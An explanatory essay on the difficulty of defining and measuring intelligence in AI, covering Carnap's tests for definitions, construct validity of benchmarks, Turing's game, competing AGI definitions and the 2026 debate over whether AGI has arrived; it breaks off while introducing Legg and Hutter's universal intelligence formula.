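# Why intelligence is hard to define for AI, and hard to measure with one number

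## What a working definition is, and who needs one for AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the usual name for computer systems that do things people do by thinking, and for the research that produces them. Researchers have used the name since the 1950s without agreeing on what it means, mostly because they have not agreed on a definition of intelligence. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang cites a 2018 survey in which Monett and Lewis identified hundreds of definitions of intelligence.

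The dispute involves two questions. The first is whether anyone can define intelligence without reference to people. Most attempts at a definition are modeled on humans, but a definition that follows them too closely excludes machines from the start. The second is whether intelligence is a single quantity, like mass, that one number could express, or a loose family of abilities, where a person or machine can be strong in some and weak in others. Psychologists have argued over the second question since the early twentieth century, and it arises again when AI developers rank their systems by one overall score.

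### What "AI" names

People use "AI" to mean a research field, a class of products, or a property that a machine might have. Many arguments about AI go wrong because people shift between these meanings.

John McCarthy coined the name "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reads the name as marketing from the outset. In her account, McCarthy's group needed a name that would cover a set of unlike problems, appeal to a funder and keep some distance from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's neighbouring research. Reviewers for the field's journals and conferences can now usually decide whether a submission belongs there by comparing it with what AI researchers already do, but researchers still disagree about the goal. Stuart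 Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, whose scheme the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces, sorts the possible goals into four: systems that think like humans, act like humans, think rationally or act rationally.

Companies also sell products as AI. Bender's examples include programs that predict the shape of a protein, choose chess moves, transcribe speech, recommend purchases and match photographs of faces. Bender thinks the shared label creates the illusion of one flexible technology, when these are separate systems built for separate purposes. That description fits chess programs and protein predictors, but it fits language models (AI systems trained to predict text, the basis of current chatbots) less well, since a single model can now translate, write software and prove theorems. In any case, companies can call whatever they like AI, so the label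 is little evidence of what a product is.

It is harder to define intelligence as a property, which means saying what a machine must be like, or be able to do, to count as intelligent. Bender asks whether a system is AI if it does something that previously only people could do (the "some task" reading) or only if it can do anything people can do (the "every task" reading). A pocket calculator would count as AI on the first reading, but no individual person would meet the standard set by the second.

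### Dictionary, working and operational definitions

A dictionary definition describes how people use a word. Merriam-Webster's entry for AI, which Aalto University's *Defining artificial intelligence* quotes for students, is "the capability of computer systems or algorithms to imitate intelligent human behavior". This is fine as a description of usage, but it doesn't help with hard cases because it uses the word "intelligent" itself.

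A working definition is prescriptive, in Wang's terms. A researcher or team decides how to use a word for some purpose, and others may or may not follow. The definition has to be good enough to sort cases and guide measurement, but its adopters don't claim it captures the essence of the thing. Wang observes that researchers who regard all talk of definitions as a waste of time still have a working definition, which shows in the goals they choose and the standards they use to judge success. If the definition is left unspoken, some design decisions in a project may rest on one idea of AI and others on an incompatible one, which no technical fix will solve.

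An operational definition identifies a thing with a procedure for measuring it, so intelligence would be whatever a particular test measures. The idea comes from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to devise new ones, and he had good reason to wonder what "pressure" meant where no instrument could measure it. In 1927 he wrote that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this view, the length a builder measures with a metre stick and the length an astronomer measures by timing a light signal to the moon are, strictly, two concepts. They may share a name as long as the two methods give the same numbers wherever both work.

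Most philosophers came to reject the doctrine, for reasons given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). Carl Hempel objected that it would leave science with endless concepts of length and temperature, one for each way of measuring them. Donald Gillies pointed out that if a concept means only the procedure for measuring it, nobody can sensibly ask whether the procedure is a good one. In AI, for example, if "mathematical ability" simply meant the score on one set of problems, a system that had memorised the answers would have the ability in full. Bridgman later conceded that his 1927 remark went too far when taken out of context. Psychologists kept a milder version of the doctrine, in which an operational definition is a choice of indicator that later evidence may overturn. Such a definition is one kind of working definition.

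### Carnap's four tests

To tell good working definitions from bad ones, Wang borrows criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. In 1950 Carnap described a method, which he called explication, of replacing a vague concept with a more exact one for some theoretical purpose. One of his examples is "fish". The everyday word once covered whales, and it still works well enough for a fishmonger. Biologists replaced it with a narrower concept, roughly "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which excludes whales. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the example of "planet", which astronomers redefined in 2006 in a way that excludes Pluto. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, explains that an inexact concept has no single correct replacement, only more and less adequate ones. Carnap judged adequacy by four tests, each a matter of degree.

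**Similarity to ordinary use.** The new concept should be able to replace the old one in the contexts that matter, though some cases may be classified differently. Wang holds that a definition that does not fit an average human being is not a definition of intelligence. It also cannot depend on human biology or history, because then animal and machine intelligence would be contradictions in terms. And it should not include programs that sort lists or do arithmetic, which most people do not regard as intelligent.

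**Exactness** means that the new concept should have clearer boundaries than the old one. Defining intelligence as "the capacity for thought" only moves the vagueness to another word, so Wang excludes "mind", "thinking" and "consciousness" unless someone defines them first. If intelligence comes in degrees, the definition should also give some guidance on how to determine the degree. Mathematics gives limited help. Probability has precise axioms, but people still dispute how to interpret them when applying them to the world.

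**Fruitfulness.** Carnap meant that scientists should be able to use the concept to state many laws or generalisations. Wang, who wants to build something, emphasises guidance on which features of human intelligence a designer must reproduce and which are irrelevant. A definition based on test scores might meet Carnap's standard but not Wang's, because it could support many statistical regularities without helping an engineer decide what to build.

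**Simplicity.** Carnap treated this as a tie-breaker among candidates that do about equally well on the other three.

The tests often conflict. Wang accepts that the final choice is a compromise, and that researchers weigh the tests differently. The tests therefore cannot give a definition a single score, but they do make its trade-offs easier to see. They apply to every definition of intelligence in the sections that follow.

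The philosopher Peter Strawson thought this method evasive, arguing in 1963 that to replace a troublesome everyday concept with a tidy scientific one is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary words and disappear when stated more precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* follows the exchange into the recent literature, where some philosophers sharpen the contrast and others try to reconcile the two views. For AI, the force of the objection probably depends on who is asking. An engineer who wants to compare two systems loses nothing by changing the subject, but someone who wants to know whether a machine is intelligent in the way that people are has good reason to insist on the similarity test.

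### How temperature became a number

Temperature is one of Carnap's standard examples of a successful replacement. People began with "warm", moved to the comparison "warmer than", and arrived at "25 degrees". The last step took a long time, and Granados Mateo retells its history in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, drawing on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang.

A temperature scale needs fixed points, and the boiling point of water, which seemed an obvious choice, proved hard to establish. In 1776, when the Royal Society appointed a committee on the matter, the best thermometers gave boiling points that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan naturalist, spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled. Experimenters eventually found that steam at standard pressure was a more reliable reference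 than the boiling water itself.

A second problem was that a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that agree at freezing and at boiling may disagree in between. To find out which liquid expands evenly, an experimenter would need a thermometer already known to be reliable. In the nineteenth century, Henri Victor Regnault avoided this circularity by testing only whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made with different sorts of glass differed by more than 5 °C at high temperatures, while air thermometers stayed within about 0.3 °C of each other even when Regnault varied the density of the air. This was a good reason to prefer the air thermometer, though it didn't prove it right, and the later theory of gases provided a better reason.

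Temperature does very well on Carnap's tests. Things that feel hotter usually have higher temperatures, though at room temperature a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one. The concept is exact, appears in laws about gases and engines, and can be expressed as a single number.

The figure still needs careful reading. The zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary, so an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C (*Measurement in Science*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 140 and 86, and 140 is not twice 86. IQ, a test score rescaled so that the reference population averages 100, has no natural zero either, so a score of 140 doesn't show that a person is twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70.

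Temperature may also be too optimistic a precedent for intelligence. Aristotle classed hotness with justice and health, as qualities that come in degrees but are not quantities. Physicists have since put hotness on a scale, but nobody has done the same for justice, and it isn't obvious in advance whether intelligence is more like hotness or justice.

### Scores, correlation and construct validity

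For intelligence, the counterpart of a thermometer is a test, which is a set of tasks that a person or a machine attempts under fixed conditions. A score is the number that a marking rule assigns to the result, such as the percentage of right answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems.

Regnault compared thermometers with one another, and psychologists do something similar with tests. Their basic tool is the correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. Suppose five people take a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test. The average is 6 in vocabulary and 13 in arithmetic.

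| Person | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Vocabulary, distance from average | Arithmetic, distance from average | Product of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 12 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| Ben | 5 | 11 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Carla | 6 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dev | 7 | 15 | +1 | +2 | 2 |
| Eva | 8 | 14 | +2 | +1 | 2 |

The products are positive when someone is above average on both tests or below average on both, and here they add up to 8. The correlation is this total divided by the largest value it could have reached given how spread out the scores are, which is the square root of the two sums of squared distances multiplied together. Each sum is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, so the divisor is √(10 × 10) = 10 and the correlation is 0.8. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the other, though the rankings differ somewhat. A correlation of 0 would mean no such tendency, and −1 would mean the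 scores move in exactly opposite directions.

Correlation is a looser kind of agreement than Regnault wanted. It concerns relative standing, so two tests can correlate perfectly even if every score on one is 50 points higher than on the other. The correlation alone also doesn't establish a cause. The five people might differ in some general mental ability (the "general factor" that many psychologists infer from such correlations), in schooling, or in how well they slept.

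Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists have used the term since the 1950s, and several AI researchers now want to apply it to benchmarks. The reason, according to Ryan Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), is that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it scores on one mathematics benchmark. A benchmark score can misrepresent that ability in several ways. The system may have seen the questions during training, which researchers call contamination. The answer key may contain mistakes. In some studies, trivial changes such as new names in an arithmetic problem altered performance drastically, which suggests that the original score reflected something narrower than arithmetic.

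Psychologists judge construct validity by checking a test against what else they know about the property. Scores should agree with other measures of the same property and predict what it ought to predict. Kearns argues that AI researchers can do the same by estimating an ability from many benchmarks at once, because the faults of individual benchmarks should tend to average out. This holds for independent faults, but if the answers to a dozen mathematics benchmarks have leaked into the same training data, the average will be too high as well.

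### Who needs a definition

Research groups need a definition to know their goal, and rival groups need some overlap in their definitions to agree on what counts as progress. Lawmakers need one to specify which systems a statute covers. In a handbook of legal definitions for Aspen Digital, Nicholas Garcia and Eleanor Tursman start from the premise that no single definition is correct. They describe how drafters struggle to write a definition that is neither so narrow that companies can easily evade it nor so broad that it covers ordinary software.

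The parties to a contract may also need a working definition. Under terms that OpenAI announced in October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology lasted until the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most or all mental tasks. An independent panel of experts was to verify any declaration that AGI had arrived. The clause was no longer in force by April 2026, when the software developer Simon Willison wrote a history of it.

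Anyone who reads a claim that AGI is here has the same problem as that panel, but without a contract. Segessenmann and Stadelmann (2026), in *AI*, argue that competing definitions of AI reflect different philosophical assumptions more than disagreement over evidence. If they are right, two people could accept every benchmark score for a system and still disagree about whether it is intelligent, and another benchmark would not resolve their disagreement.

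## Defining AI by what people can do

People are the one example of intelligence that everybody accepts, so any definition has to start from them or come back to them. Most researchers have gone further and made human performance the standard, for good reasons. Nobody can directly observe another person's understanding. Teachers and employers judge people by what they say and do, and usually judge them well enough, so it seems fair to treat a machine the same way. The history of temperature is encouraging too, since physicists had to begin with what felt hot to the touch and later developed instruments that they trusted over touch.

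### The human standard from Turing to McCarthy

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing asked whether machines can think but declined to define "machine" or "think". He reasoned that if common usage fixed the meaning of the words, a Gallup poll could settle the question, which he considered absurd. He replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator misidentifies the players as often as before.

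Turing's substitution is much like the explications Carnap described in the same year. The game is also better designed than many later definitions. The interrogator may ask about anything, so a machine can't pass with a single skill, but it only has to do as well as an ordinary person. In Turing's sample conversation, the player refuses to write a sonnet and gets a sum wrong.

The weak point is the interrogator. Bender recalls ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966 that imitated a psychotherapist by using a few simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. By March 2025, chatbots imitated people much better. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that judges in one test picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans, which is odd if humans are the standard.

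The researchers who named the field also judged machines by comparison with people, but without Turing's imitation game. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) hoped to make machines "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans". They described the problem of AI as making a machine behave in ways that would be called intelligent in a human. In 1968 Minsky defined AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Elaine Rich and Kevin Knight's 1991 textbook, quoted in Daily Philosophy's *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, gives the field the more modest aim of getting computers to do whatever people, "at the moment", do better.

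McCarthy knew this was a stopgap. In a list of questions and answers about AI for lay readers, he asked whether there was a solid definition of intelligence that did not depend on human intelligence. He answered "Not yet", because researchers could not say in general which kinds of computation they wanted to call intelligent.

### One task or every task

Bender's "some task" and "every task" readings both start from a list of things people can do. The first requires a system to do at least one of them, and the second requires it to do them all.

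The phrase "people can do" also leaves unclear whether it means some people or all people, an ambiguity Bender hints at by asking what counts as something people can do. If a task counts when at least one person can do it, the list of tasks includes heart surgery and simultaneous interpreting from Finnish into Korean, and nobody alive can do everything on it. If a task counts only when everyone can do it, the list is practically empty, because people include infants and patients in a coma. Most people who speak of "anything people can do" seem to mean the first list.

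This section uses four cases, which are a pocket calculator, a chess program, an AI agent from 2026 and a nurse. An agent is a language model that carries out work in many steps, usually on a computer. The example here is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Fried (2026) reports that OpenAI says the model can lay out a circuit board and fill out a draft tax return, and that it helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers.

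On the "some task" reading, all four pass. The calculator does long division and the chess program plays chess, both of which only people could once do, and the agent and the nurse can each do many such tasks. On the "every task" reading, all four fail. The calculator cannot play chess, the chess program cannot divide, the agent cannot change a dressing, and the nurse cannot interpret from Finnish into Korean. Neither reading separates any of the four from the others, and a working definition should at least sort cases. The nurse isn't artificial, but a machine with exactly the nurse's abilities would also fail on the "every task" reading, and a definition of intelligence that an ordinary person cannot meet fails the test of similarity to ordinary use, as Wang insists.

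Limiting the definition to tasks that *require* intelligence in people, as Minsky does, doesn't solve the problem. Daily Philosophy tests a near-identical definition, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, on three tasks: adding two numbers, giving change for a drink, and switching an air conditioner on and off to keep a room at the right temperature. People need intelligence for all three, but simple mechanical devices can do them. The mistake is to treat the way people do a task as a feature of the task.

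Some people who use the "every task" reading probably mean it literally. They want to know when machines could match humanity as a whole, which is a sensible question when planning for the effects of AI on work, but a different one from whether a given system is intelligent. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) also shows that "every task" needs a limit. If the list can include any problem at all, it will include some that no algorithm can solve, such as deciding for every possible computer program whether it will eventually stop. If the list is narrower, the definition depends on who chooses the tasks. Only this second point bears on Bender's question, since people can't solve the stopping problem in general either.

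### The AI effect

The definitions above depend on the date. The Dartmouth group wrote of problems "now" reserved for humans, and Rich and Knight of what people do better "at the moment". If the list of tasks stays fixed at what only people could do in 1600, a calculator will always count as AI. If someone keeps the list up to date, each task drops off it once a machine masters it, so AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, stopped qualifying as AI when it won. Daily Philosophy calls Rich and Knight's wording self-defeating for this reason.

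Researchers use the term "AI effect" for the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives several examples. Chess was treated as a measure of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and it then mattered much less in arguments about intelligence. An image classifier did better than estimated human performance in 2015. GPT-4 later scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-4.5 drew little attention when it passed the Turing test in 2025. Deni Ellis Béchard, who wrote the article, reports a friend's suggestion that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike, and perhaps superhuman.

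The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter explains the AI effect as a defence of human distinction. In his account, whenever a machine does something thought to require "real intelligence", people change their definition to exclude it and call the ability mechanical. A less cynical explanation is that people learn from the machine what the task requires. Among people, skill at chess goes along with planning, patience and the ability to learn many other things, so it was reasonable to guess that a machine would need all of that too. Deep Blue won in 1997 largely by examining some 200 million positions a second, and could do nothing else. Its win showed that a machine could play chess well without those broader abilities, which gave people a reason to stop treating chess as a sign of intelligence.

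The two explanations make different predictions when a machine's ability is not narrow. If people are only learning from experience, they should trust an exam less after a machine passes it by a trick, but take notice when a machine that passes it can also write software, translate and answer questions about medicine. GPT-4 passed the bar exam and could do all of these things, yet the reaction was muted, which is some evidence for Hofstadter's explanation. The Turing test is harder to interpret, because ELIZA had given people good reason to distrust it decades earlier. Researchers can avoid the suspicion of moving the goalposts by fixing the list of tasks, and the score that will count, before they test the next system.

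### Definitions in between

Most current definitions of AGI are meant to avoid both extremes by requiring an AI to do most tasks, or the tasks of a particular kind of person. Each leaves some parameters unstated. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. The table compares four common wordings on similar points, and on whether physical tasks count.

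| Wording | Which people? | Which tasks? | How well? | Physical tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "most economically valuable work" | Workers, otherwise unspecified | More than half of paid work, by some measure | Better than people | Yes, if paid |
| What a typical human can do | The average or median adult | Usually unstated | About as well | Usually unstated |
| What a well-educated adult can do | Adults with a good education | Ten areas of mental ability | As well, across the whole profile | No |
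| "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" | Any one person, or people in general | Almost all mental tasks | Unstated | Disputed |

The best-known definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on economic work is in OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of its aims: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This excludes calculators and chess programs, but an individual person, such as a nurse, would not meet the standard either, because no one person outperforms others at most kinds of work. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, and each would give a different date for the arrival of AGI. The definition includes manual work, which people often don't have in mind when they speak of intelligence, and leaves out looking after one's own children because it is unpaid.

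The economic wording has its own version of the AI effect. When machines do a job cheaply, the job is worth less, so tasks that machines master tend to stop being economically valuable. Some forecasters avoid this by asking when AI could take over more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025. Aguilera Briones also objects that economic value is not a mental property. A company may, for example, replace a worker with a system that is merely cheaper.

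The typical human is an easy standard to use for one task but a surprisingly hard one to use for many. Suppose adults take ten mental tests whose scores are unrelated to one another. An adult has a 1 in 2 chance of reaching the median on each test, and so a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it on all ten (1/2 multiplied by itself ten times).

People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, which raises the share of adults who reach the median on all ten. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, that share is one in eleven. To see why, we can model each score as its own random number minus a random number shared by all ten tests, with all eleven numbers drawn independently from the same bell curve. Any two scores then correlate at 0.5, and all ten are above the median only when the shared number is the smallest of the eleven. Ten adults in eleven would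 therefore fall below the median on at least one test, so requiring a machine to match the median person on every test would set a standard that most adults don't meet.

**The well-educated adult.** Thirty-three authors proposed this standard in 2025 and drew its ten areas from an established psychological theory of human abilities. It is the most precise of the four wordings. However, many adults who never finished school would fail it, and nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. This does no harm when the standard is a target for engineers, but it is a flaw in a definition of intelligence.

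**Almost all cognitive tasks.** The word "cognitive" excludes lifting, carrying and digestion. Digestion is another problem for Rich and Knight's definition, according to Daily Philosophy, because people are currently much better at it than machines. It is less clear which tasks count as cognitive, since physical tasks such as surgery and driving also involve a lot of mental work. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, cited on Oxford University Press's blog (2024), instead said that machines should do most of the things humans can do, specifically those thought to require intelligence. This is circular, because it uses the word "intelligence" to define intelligence in machines.

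Small differences in wording can shift forecasts by decades. In one set of expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median forecast for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so if both questions concern what machines could do, the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many of the experts responded more to the wording than to the condition it described.

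Another possibility is to use several levels instead of a single threshold. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades systems by performance, from emerging through competent, expert and virtuoso to superhuman, and separately by whether they are narrow or general. A chess program can then be rated superhuman and narrow without anyone deciding whether it is intelligent. Someone still has to choose which tasks a system must perform to count as general.

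### Has AGI arrived?

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to computer science. They concluded that current language models already have the kind of general intelligence humans have. They started from the wording in the last row of the table, which they interpreted as breadth (ability in mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work) and depth (strong performance in each).

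They then removed several demands that people make of machines but not of one another. According to Johnson's account of their argument, general intelligence does not require perfection, or mastery of every field, since no individual can do every cognitive task. It does not require a body either, and they gave the example of Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Their evidence came in three tiers, from lowest to highest: ordinary conversation; expert performance, including gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They judged that the leading models had met the lower two.

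Their argument is stronger than their definition. Almost nobody can do almost all of the cognitive tasks that some human can do, so if "a human" means people collectively, the nurse doesn't meet the starting definition. When they add that no individual can do everything, they in effect replace that definition with a comparison between a language model and one competent person. This comparison is fairer, and their case rests on it.

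Within days, the philosopher Edward Feser objected to the definition on three grounds in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026). He argues that it is circular if "cognitive" tasks are those that require intelligence. He also argues that it is too broad, because a mere simulation of intelligence could meet it, just as pyrite would meet a definition of gold as "a yellowish metal". Finally, he argues that it mistakes the effects of intelligence for its essence, which he takes to be the connected abilities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

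The four partly answer the charge of circularity by listing the domains they had in mind, but a critic can still ask why they chose those domains and no others. Feser's third objection is stronger than it may seem. An infant cannot do mathematics or science, yet few people would say that infants lack human intelligence. Feser can explain this because, on his view, a capacity can be present while immaturity or brain damage blocks its effects. A definition based on tasks implies only that infants fail them.

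The comparison with gold is less convincing. A miner who doubts a nugget can test it, but Feser offers no corresponding test for intelligence. In Feser's view, software responds only to the physical form of words and never to their meaning, so better performance only makes the simulation more convincing, just as a better conjuror is no closer to real magic. If he is right, no score an AI system achieves bears on whether it is intelligent. Feser and the *Nature* authors disagree about whether intelligence is a matter of what a system can do. Each side assumes its own answer, so further testing can't decide between them.

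The philosopher Tim Maudlin took a position between the two in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which the philosophy news site Daily Nous published as a report on the article. A computer that looked up its replies in a gigantic table, with a sensible reply to every message anyone could type, would pass any typed test, and nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could never exist, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, ways to fill a message of 100 words, and the visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Maudlin's point is about the concept of intelligence. If an unintelligent system could in principle give all the right answers, then intelligence cannot consist in giving them.

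Behaviour can still be evidence of intelligence, but Maudlin thinks we should consider where the behaviour came from. Shoppers can recognise real fruit at a glance until they learn that people are making good imitations. Similarly, knowing that engineers built a system to produce humanlike text makes that text weaker evidence of intelligence. This is a fair point, but Maudlin also argues that language models are proof that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. That argument assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

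Another reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), points out that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The longer phrase has its own meaning in business, so a reader could agree that a language model has general intelligence in the modest sense of the *Nature* article and still deny that it outperforms people at most paid work.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era" and told them "I think we're there" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He also left readers to decide for themselves whether the model qualified. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the same briefing and, now that no contract depended on it, a "mission concept or spiritual concept".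 Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

Whether Brockman was right depends on which of OpenAI's definitions one uses. Constantin gives the company's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which readers can interpret as they like. The Charter's definition is stricter. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides it into breadth and autonomy, and finds that Astra goes further on autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra scored 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows.

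These are large gains, but the scores are percentages of tasks completed. The Charter's definition requires a system to outperform people, and the scores don't show how often a professional would have completed the same tasks. The tests also cover work at a computer, while most of what nurses, builders and cooks do happens elsewhere. So the published scores don't establish AGI in the Charter's sense. By the standard of the *Nature* article, however, weaker models had already qualified by February, at least seven months before Brockman's statement.

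### Scoring the definitions

If the verdict depends on the wording, one might try to grade the wordings. Aguilera Briones did this in June 2026, on the assumption that a definition of AGI should let independent judges settle whether a system has met it. The paper has five criteria, each with a mark of low, partial or high, and no overall total:

- whether the definition yields a test that competent judges could agree on
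- whether it demands breadth, over a range of tasks that nobody can adjust afterwards
- whether it states if a system must act autonomously
- whether it specifies the people or the standard for comparison
- whether the same rule would give comparable results over time

The paper also records who wrote each definition, who may revise it and who profits from a verdict, but does not score this information. Aguilera Briones then examined what each kind of definition implied about a claim common in debate, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

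| What the definition counts | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Can be AGI, if the chosen tasks suffice |
| Economic substitution | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence on jobs |
| Level reached (Google DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | "Emerging" only |
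| Match with a well-educated adult | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | Not AGI |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | Not AGI |

The last row is the researcher François Chollet's definition, which does not count performance in itself. The definition most favourable to the claim has the lowest marks in the table. It lets the claimant pick the tasks and the people for comparison, even after seeing the results. The claim also gets its persuasive force from the phrase "well-educated adult", which in its strict form requires a match across all ten areas. A model can beat such an adult at many tasks and still do badly in some of the areas, and the models in the 2025 evaluation had serious deficits in long-term memory.

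There are good reasons not to rely on the marks. One person chose the definitions, devised the criteria, awarded the marks and wrote the claim, and according to the paper, nobody else has yet tested whether the procedure gives them the same results. The verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025. In 2026 Astra scored far higher on the next version of the puzzles used for the last row, so that verdict may not hold for newer systems. The marks also apply to only one purpose. A forecaster, or a regulator who wants an early warning, could reasonably prefer a rougher definition that is met sooner. The paper still supports the modest conclusion that the same evidence can lead to different verdicts under different definitions, so a person who announces AGI should state in advance which definition they are using.

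### Vague words with clear central cases

Chen and colleagues respond to demands for precision by arguing that people can recognise clear cases of general intelligence without an exact threshold. They hold that there is no "bright line" test and that any such threshold is "inevitably arbitrary". Humans, for example, clearly have general intelligence, while a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, however good it is at sums.

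Many useful words are vague in this way. Nobody can say how many hairs a person must lose to be bald, but people use the word without trouble. The reply also does better than both of Bender's readings on the cases they got wrong, because it excludes the calculator and includes the nurse by stipulation. The chess program is hardly more difficult, since it resembles the calculator in every way that seems to matter, and almost anyone would classify the two the same way.

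The agent is the difficult case, and the comparison with baldness helps to explain why. Heads of hair lie roughly along one line from full to bald, so people disagree about a doubtful head only over where to draw the boundary. Astra doesn't lie on a single line between a calculator and a nurse, because it is far better than the nurse at programming and at finding security flaws but has no hands. To decide which it resembles more, someone must first decide how much each difference matters, and the clear cases don't settle that.

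People call many different things furniture, and the variety shows which features are optional. General intelligence has only one undisputed example, which is humans. Every normal adult has a body and a childhood, learned from other people and can reason in words, and any of these might be essential or incidental. The *Nature* authors treat the body as incidental because people would credit an alien that communicated only by radio with intelligence. Another commenter at Daily Nous, Daniel Story, noticed an inconsistency. If AGI means doing almost all the cognitive tasks that humans do, and those tasks include controlling one's movements, the alien may be intelligent and still not have AGI. The authors had defined the term by reference to humans and then accused their critics of bias for doing the same.

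Humans may not be a valid example of general intelligence. The *Nature* paper acknowledges the view that general intelligence does not exist, even in humans, but sets it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. Majumdar's paper gives some reason to take this view seriously. Human competence is adapted to a fairly narrow range of circumstances, and people fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine.

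An arbitrary line is also less of a problem than the reply suggests. Turning eighteen doesn't change a person's judgement, yet many countries use that age to decide who may vote, because officials need a rule that gives the same answer for everyone. The panel that was to verify OpenAI's declaration of AGI would have needed such a line, and so does a lawmaker who wants to regulate AGI by name. For conversation, the clear cases may be enough. People who think only the quality of the answers matters will agree about the calculator and the nurse with people who think a body and a childhood matter too, even if they still disagree about Astra.

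## Definitions that try to leave people out

Several researchers have tried to avoid these difficulties by defining intelligence for any agent, meaning anything that takes in information and acts on it, including people, rats, robots and AI systems. Such a definition could put the nurse and the chess program on one scale, and it wouldn't change whenever a machine learned a human skill. But every proposal so far requires its users to choose something, such as a programming language, a list of tasks or a standard of usefulness, and that choice tends to bring human judgment back into the definition.

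### Universal intelligence

The best-known proposal comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected experts' definitions of human intelligence and looked for what they had in common. They concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula:

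Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. It could be a maze, a card game or a simulated city.
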